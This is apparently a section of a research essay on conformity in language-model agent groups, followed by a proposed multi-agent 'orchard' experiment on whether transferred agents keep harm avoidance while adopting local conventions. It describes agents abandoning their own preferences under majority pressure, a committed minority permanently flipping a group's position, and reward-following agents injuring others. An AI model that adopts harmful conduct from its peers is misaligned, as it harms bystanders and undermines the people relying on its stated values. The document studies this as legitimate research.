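Language models can also change their answers because others disagree, without any reward or penalty. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this in nine models with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration" to "cats" and "dogs". In the main simulations, 50 copies of a model each held one opinion from a pair. At each step, the program picked one copy, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked which opinion it supported. The copies had no memory and did not see their own previous answer.

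If *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½ {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning, which favours the first opinion when *h* is positive. The same equation describes a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the others but also responds to an external magnetic field.

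For example, take a model with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. When the others are evenly divided, it chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts from an even split will usually settle on that opinion. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the group can stay there, with about 94% of agents supporting the view that the model itself favours less. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. A group can become trapped in this way only if *β* is greater than 1 and the leaning is weaker than a critical value:

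*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

For *β* = 2 the critical value is about 0.27, so with a leaning of 0.4 the group would return to the first opinion.

By this measure, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B. The figure was about 60% for a small version of Gemini and about 30% for a small version of GPT-5, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. De Marzo and colleagues checked the predictions on 20 opinion pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered.

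Temporary influence could have a lasting effect. In one simulation, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on "gender self-identification". The group switched positions and did not switch back after the 35 agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. For some opinions, a committed minority equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to change the group's position permanently.

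These calculations apply to whole groups, and a lone newcomer is in a weaker position. A group can recover because a few agents switch back to the opinion they prefer, which makes it easier for others to follow. A newcomer among residents that never change doesn't have this help. If all the residents hold the second opinion, *m* is close to −1. By the same formula, the model with a leaning of 0.2 would keep to its own preference only about 4% of the time, and the model with a leaning of 0.4 only about 8%, although a group of such models would have recovered. An agent would need a leaning greater than 1 to keep to its preference more often than not.

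Harm avoidance might be that strong, but the study doesn't show whether it is. In the study, a group is "misaligned" if it settles on the side its members would not have chosen from an even split, and that side could be a preference for cats. The agents only stated opinions in a few words, and nobody was better or worse off as a result. A model that changes its answer about drug policy after seeing 49 others might still refuse to injure a picker after watching 49 residents do so. However, the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' debates copied their group's quirks in actions as well as words, so a preference for the majority's view could well extend to the majority's conduct.

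An orchard experiment could measure this directly by varying the share of residents who take the shortcut, from none to all, while keeping the payoffs and the danger to the pickers the same. The newcomer's retention rate at each level would show how much its restraint depended on the residents' example. Researchers could then return it to its home population. De Marzo and colleagues' agents carry nothing from one decision to the next, so one that had given in to a harmful majority would go back to its old answer as soon as it saw the old majority. An agent that kept taking the shortcut at home would have learned to do so from its hosts and would no longer need their example.

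## Measuring harm avoidance and convention change together

Researchers could measure how firmly a newcomer avoids harm by varying how many residents take the shortcut, but they would also need to know whether the same newcomer had changed which side of the path it uses. No published study appears to have measured both, so the following design is a proposal. Its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

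Researchers would train populations of foragers in identical orchards until they had five populations that pass on the left and five that pass on the right. All ten would use the beam to punish taking the shortcut and eating a harmless berry of a particular colour, blue in the left-passing populations and red in the right-passing ones. The researchers would then freeze an agent's weights and move it to another population, where it would replace a resident.

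### Two rates and an index

The retention rate, *H*, is the share of harm opportunities in the host population in which the newcomer still refrains. A harm opportunity arises when the newcomer reaches the entrance to the shortcut with better bushes beyond it and somebody picking below. The adoption rate, *C*, is the share of meetings in which the newcomer passes on its hosts' side. Suppose a newcomer refrains in 180 of 200 harm opportunities and passes on the right in 380 of 400 meetings:

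*H* = 180/200 = 0.90

*C* = 380/400 = 0.95

index = *H* + *C* − 1 = 0.85

Three hypothetical agents illustrate how the index works. The reward follower does whatever is rewarded in the host population, the habitual agent behaves as it did in its original population, and the selective agent shows the contrast that the hypothesis predicts.

| Agent | *H* | *C* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follower | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
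| Creature of habit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Selective agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

If a newcomer always passes on one side or the other, 1 − *C* is the share of meetings in which it keeps to its home side. The index is then *H* − (1 − *C*), which measures how much better the newcomer keeps the harm rule than its home passing convention. An agent that loses all its home rules at the same rate scores 0, whatever that rate is. A plain average of *H* and *C* would give the reward follower 0.53 and the creature of habit 0.50, making both look half successful.

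Some newcomers will stop on the path instead of choosing a side. Researchers should count these stops separately, because otherwise 1 − *C* would include hesitation as well as old habit. Olson recommended giving programs an "uncertain" option when testing their moral verdicts for a similar reason.

The index can't replace the two rates, because a score of 0.50 could come from an agent that never injures anyone but passes on the wrong side half the time, or from one that always passes correctly but injures a picker in half the cases where it could. Both rates also need a baseline from the home population. If the agent refrained from harm only 92% of the time at home, a retention rate of 0.90 means its behavior barely changed.

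Olson and Forbus's Inverted World results provide real values for the index. Their program with built-in principles scores about 0.81 (28/34 + 74/75 − 1), and the version without those principles scores 0. Both versions judged every case correctly when trained on ordinary evaluations instead, so they had the same baseline.

The overall index of 0.81 also obscures a large difference between verdicts based on prohibitions (0.99) and those based on the duty to help (0.13). Researchers using the orchard should likewise calculate a separate index for each kind of harm.

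### Hosts that punish, ignore or reward harm

A newcomer may avoid harming the host population's residents only because they would punish it, or because harming them brings no gain. Researchers could therefore use three versions of each host population. In the table, the shortcut gives the newcomer berries worth 3 extra points. Residents that punish the shortcut hit four in five offenders, and an offender loses 35 points each time it is hit. Residents that reward the shortcut hand over berries worth 5 points.

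| | Host punishes | Host ignores | Host rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra berries | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Average effect of the residents' response | −28 | 0 | +5 |
| **Newcomer's total** | **−25** | **+3** | **+8** |
| Picker's loss from injury | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Likely *H* of the reward follower | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Likely *H* of the selective agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In a host population that punishes the shortcut, the reward follower would have an index of 0.90 and be indistinguishable from the selective agent. Only the other two host populations can show the difference between them. The population that rewards harm is the harder test, but results from the one that ignores harm are easier to interpret, because it removes the old penalty without adding pressure to injure anyone.

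A newcomer can respond to these differences only if it can observe them. Researchers could program one resident in each of the three hosts to take the shortcut at the same fixed times, so that the newcomer sees how the others react. If the schedules differed, the hosts would also differ in how dangerous they are and in the example they set. Residents in all three should keep enforcing their own berry taboo, so that the newcomer still has a local convention to learn.

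### A silly rule with the same enforcement

If the newcomer still avoids the shortcut when nobody punishes it, this may only be because its home population trained it more thoroughly on that rule than on the rule about passing. The berry taboo controls for this. Researchers would make blue berries worth 3 points more than others, so that breaking the taboo brings the same gain as taking the shortcut. They would also match how often agents meet each temptation and how often they are punished for giving in.

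Let *S* be the share of chances to eat a blue berry that a left-passing newcomer declines when its hosts have no rule against eating them. If *H* is 0.90 and *S* is 0.88, rules that the home population enforced tend to last, and they last about as well whether or not they prevent injury. If *H* is 0.90 but *S* is 0.15, the newcomer treats the two rules very differently even though it learned them under the same penalties.

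Köster and colleagues also gave their two taboos the same penalty, but their results show that equal penalties aren't enough. Some populations with only the poison taboo learned to punish accurately and later relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while populations with both taboos did not relapse. Researchers should therefore count how many offences of each kind the residents actually punish, and how often they punish innocent agents.

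The hosts' taboo on red berries is also a useful test, because a newcomer might change sides just to avoid collisions. If it changes sides but keeps eating red berries, there is only weak evidence that it adopts arbitrary conventions.

### Unfamiliar partners and undetected rules

Unfamiliar partners could themselves disturb a newcomer's behaviour, so researchers should also move agents between separately trained populations with the same conventions. Suppose an agent from a left-passing population refrains from harm 95% of the time at home, 91% among unfamiliar left-passers and 90% among right-passers. Unfamiliarity then accounts for four points of the fall, and the change of convention for one. The same control corrects the adoption rate. If the agent passes on the right in 15% of its meetings with unfamiliar left-passers, some of its right-passing among right-passers is probably confusion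 rather than adoption.

*Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) describes a human experiment with this kind of comparison. Each of 1,348 participants learned one of three ways of doing a joint task, then worked with a partner who had learned the same way or a different one. Participants could start only after correctly predicting the choices of the pair whose method they were learning. This ensured that everyone arrived with a convention. Foragers would need a similar check before the move. Performance improved during the task in all 12 populations, including those where partners already shared a method. A newcomer's rising score is therefore weak evidence that it is adapting, unless the score rises faster than that of an agent whose partners already share its convention.

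A newcomer may also keep its old convention because it has not noticed the new one, so researchers should tell some language-model newcomers the local rule, as Li and colleagues did. They should tell these newcomers just as much about the shortcut, including that nobody in the new population punishes it. Otherwise the newcomers would know that the passing convention had changed but not that the penalty was gone, and that difference alone could produce the predicted contrast.

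Li and colleagues also ran two scripted planners through their tests. The planner that knew the norm succeeded every time, while the one that ignored norms completed every task but always broke the norm. Running a similar pair in the orchard would confirm that a newcomer can collect berries while following both rules, and that it cannot score well by taking the shortest route.

### Restraint that was never under pressure

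Freezing an agent's weights can make retention trivial. The index gives a low score to an agent that never changes, but it could give a misleadingly high score to one that is rigid only about the shortcut. Suppose the passing side varied between training episodes but the penalty for the shortcut did not. The agent would learn to check which side others use, but would have no reason to check whether anyone still punishes the shortcut. It could then score *H* = 1.00 and *C* = 0.95 without noticing that the penalty was gone.

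Researchers could test for this by adding a rule about a particular gate that home residents enforce in only some episodes. If a newcomer uses the gate freely when nobody enforces the rule, it can evidently detect missing enforcement. If that same newcomer still avoids the shortcut, its restraint is more informative.

Experimenters should also record how often the newcomer avoids the shortcut when nobody is picking below. Its home population punishes agents for taking the shortcut at any time, but falling stones can injure someone only when the ground below is occupied. If a newcomer to a host population that doesn't punish shortcut use avoids the shortcut 90% of the time above a picker and 88% above empty ground, its behaviour has little to do with the picker. A fall from 90% to 20% would be much better evidence that it is trying not to injure the picker. This comparison is fair only if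 the agent can see who is below and has had some way to learn what falling stones do.

Some newcomers should also keep learning after the move, which puts the harm rule under real pressure.

### Scoring harm without the group's sanctions

The orchard's program has to record injuries itself and keep them separate from every agent's reward, because the residents' use of the beam can't serve as the measure of harm. In a host population that ignores injuries, a newcomer could hurt every picker without being hit by the beam once.

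Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built a set of test environments that keep these two records apart. The 98 scenarios are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless somebody intervenes. An agent moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and usually earns 100 for reaching its goal. Separately, the program logs events such as pushing someone or a person's death, and converts them into a moral cost. An agent can therefore earn a high reward and incur a high cost in the same episode. For a norm about the amount of harm done, the cost is

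cost = *w* × (harm done − least possible harm) / (greatest possible harm − least possible harm)

Here *w* is the norm's weight. If three of a possible five people come to harm, the cost is 0.6*w*.

The orchard would need some changes to this scheme. MoralityGym counts a breach of a norm against a particular act only the first time it happens in an episode, so ten pushes count no more than one. The retention rate has to count every opportunity. It also has to take account of what the agent could have done. In one group of scenarios, where the agent could push someone, pull a lever or sacrifice itself, a standard learning algorithm trained only on the task reward scored 0.192 out of 1 for moral behaviour. An agent that acted at random scored 0.955, presumably because it seldom broke a high-ranking norm. A newcomer that wanders aimlessly might also look considerate, so researchers should count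 only occasions when it could reach the shortcut and had something to gain from taking it.

The best score in those scenarios, 0.996, came from an agent whose training reward included the moral cost. Researchers could train foragers this way in their home population, but after a forager moves to the new population, its reward must exclude the measure of harm, because otherwise the test itself would train it to avoid harm.

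Another option is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action that the researcher specifies. For a single picker, this amounts to

harm = max(0, welfare after the default action − welfare after the actual one)

Suppose a picker's welfare is 10 if the newcomer takes the long way and 0 if it takes the shortcut. If the long way is the default, the shortcut causes 10 points of harm. The definition also lets researchers count only harm to a person through particular causal routes. In the orchard, they could count injuries from falling stones but not berries that a picker loses because the newcomer got there first.

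*Be Considerate* (2021) proposes agents that consider how their actions affect others' future welfare and ability to act. Researchers could adapt this by estimating how many berries a picker would collect in the rest of the episode with and without the newcomer's action. A stone that pins someone down for 50 steps would then count as more harmful than one that only bruises them.

None of these measures requires knowing what the newcomer expects to happen. An agent that sends stones down without knowing that they hurt anyone fails in a different way from one that knows. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses only an AI system's observed behaviour to derive bounds on how much harm it believes its decisions cause. This suggests that researchers could roughly infer such beliefs from data, but they would need more than the retention rate.

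### Who decides what counts as harm

A serious objection is that the designer's definition of harm could determine the result. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers stipulate that certain norms are moral and then call an agent's behaviour moral if it complies. This gives them a clear criterion, but if they chose different norms, the same behaviour could count as immoral.

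The problem is easy to calculate in MoralityGym. In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others, or push one person onto the track, which kills that person and saves the five. The designers rank two norms, one against causing harm by personal force and one against high total harm. In Rosen and colleagues' example, the higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200 and the other a weight of 1. Their formula gives these scores.

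| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal force ranks first | Score if minimising total harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in both columns, but pushing is the worst choice under one ranking and the best under the other.

The choice of default action also affects the measured harm. Suppose all the residents take the shortcut, and a resident would have crossed and dislodged the same stone if the newcomer had stayed away. If the researcher's default is what a resident would have done, the newcomer has caused no harm. If the default is the long way, and nobody else would then have crossed at that moment, the newcomer has caused 10 points of harm. *Counterfactual harm* offers no general method for choosing the default and treats the choice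 as part of the question. *Be Considerate* also lets designers weight individuals or groups differently, and a measure that gave strangers no weight would miss the injuries that matter most after a move.

The orchard avoids the worst of these problems because nobody has to be sacrificed to save anyone else, and a falling stone injures the picker under any convention. Researchers should still choose several definitions of harm before the move and calculate *H* with each. They might count injuries, losses compared with the long way, and berries that pickers lose later. If the newcomer shows the predicted contrast under all three, the result doesn't depend on one designer's preference, but if the contrast appears under only one, the finding is mainly about that definition.

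This check would not satisfy someone who thinks that harm is whatever a community treats as harm. On that view, a host population that ignores the stones has no harm rule, and a newcomer that stays off the shortcut is just keeping a custom from its old population. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, but it can show whether agents distinguish acts that injure others from acts that only break a rule.

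### Counting populations

Ten populations give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of a home and a host. The conventions differ in 50 of these pairs, and the other 40 are the same-convention control. But the 90 results are not independent, because each population appears in 18 pairs. If one left-passing population is unusually aggressive, it will affect all nine moves out of it and all nine moves into it. Each pair shares at least one population with 33 of the other 89.

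Political scientists have the same problem when they study relations between countries, since a new government in one country can change its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, developed a correction that allows for correlated errors between any two pairs that share a member. It also works when direction matters, as it does when an agent moves from one population to another. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, standard methods greatly understated the uncertainty. The correction became reliable at about 50 to 100 units, so ten populations are too few for it.

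A simpler solution is to use each population only once. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* explains that averaging over all pairs gives the right mean but, in general, the wrong standard error. It recommends using pairs with no policy in common, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* adopted this method. Suppose the index averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs. Wrongly treating the 50 mixed pairs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.88, while five separate pairs would give 0.73 to 0.97.

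Five mixed pairs use up all ten populations, so the same-convention control would need another ten. Moving more agents between the same populations, or running more episodes, makes each pair's result more precise but adds no new pairs. Episodes are often quick to run. The code behind the *High Entropy* paper, for example, plays 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second. Training new populations usually takes far longer, but it is still worth doing because scores between separately trained agents tend to cluster around several different values, and a small sample can miss a cluster.

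Researchers with only ten populations might use a permutation test. They would compare retention after moves between populations with the same convention and moves between populations with different ones, then repeat the comparison for every other way of splitting the ten populations into two groups of five. There are 126 splits in total, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Aronow and colleagues point out that this approach can reject the claim of no effect but does not give a confidence interval.

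### Curves and endpoints

A newcomer has had no chance to learn the local convention when it arrives, so *C* is low and the index is close to 0 for almost any agent that kept its rules at home. The index may also end near 0 for a newcomer that keeps learning among hosts that ignore the shortcut, if its reward does not depend on the pickers. The table shows how one such agent might change.

| Further training in the host population | *H* | *C* | Index | *S* (blue berries refused) |
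|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 episodes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 episodes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 episodes | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The intermediate rows show that the agent changed sides quickly, gave up the berry taboo more slowly and avoided the shortcut longest. Researchers who measured only the last row would conclude that it was a reward follower. Breaking either rule brings the same extra 3 points, so a slower fall in *H* than in *S* can't be due to a smaller reward for breaking the rule.

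In Köster and colleagues' taboo experiment, measuring only at the end of training would have missed the benefit of the extra silly taboo. They divided training into ten stages and treated each population as one data point. The benefit was clearest in the third and fourth stages and had disappeared by the end. Because making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, they also checked which differences remained significant after correcting for this. In the orchard experiment, researchers could avoid much of this problem by choosing one summary measure in advance, such as the number of episodes before each rate passes 0.50.

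Frozen newcomers also need a retention curve, measured over successive meetings within a visit, because the final rate doesn't distinguish a harm rule they arrived with from one they learned there. Two agents might both refrain 95% of the time by the end, even if one did so from the start and the other injured a dozen pickers before it learned.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

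The hypothesis has two parts, and researchers should decide before the move what would refute each. They might require *H* to exceed *S* by at least 0.30 in hosts that ignore the shortcut, and *C* to reach 0.80 among newcomers that know the local rule. These thresholds are debatable, but if researchers chose them after the move, they could count almost any result as a success.

The clearest evidence against harm avoidance as a general rule would be a high retention rate in hosts that punish the shortcut and a low rate in other hosts. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Like Leibo and colleagues' earlier theory, it defines norms by conventional patterns of sanctioning. An agent that had learned only to follow such patterns would start taking the shortcut and eating blue berries at about the same time.

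A high retention rate could also count against the hypothesis. If newcomers refused blue berries as persistently as they avoided the shortcut, the result would show that enforced rules last whether or not they prevent harm. It would show the same if newcomers avoided the shortcut equally often with or without someone below.

The second claim would fail if newcomers kept passing on their home side even after researchers told them the local rule and confirmed that they could follow it. It would be much weaker evidence if few newcomers adopted the rule without being told about it. If newcomers changed sides but ignored the taboo on red berries, they would have adapted only where failing to adapt caused collisions.

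If *H* fell just as far among strangers with the same conventions, harm avoidance would not have transferred, but the new conventions would not be the cause. Researchers could check whether the agents spare only those they trained with by moving two agents from the same home population into the new one and comparing how often each injures the other with how often it injures the residents.
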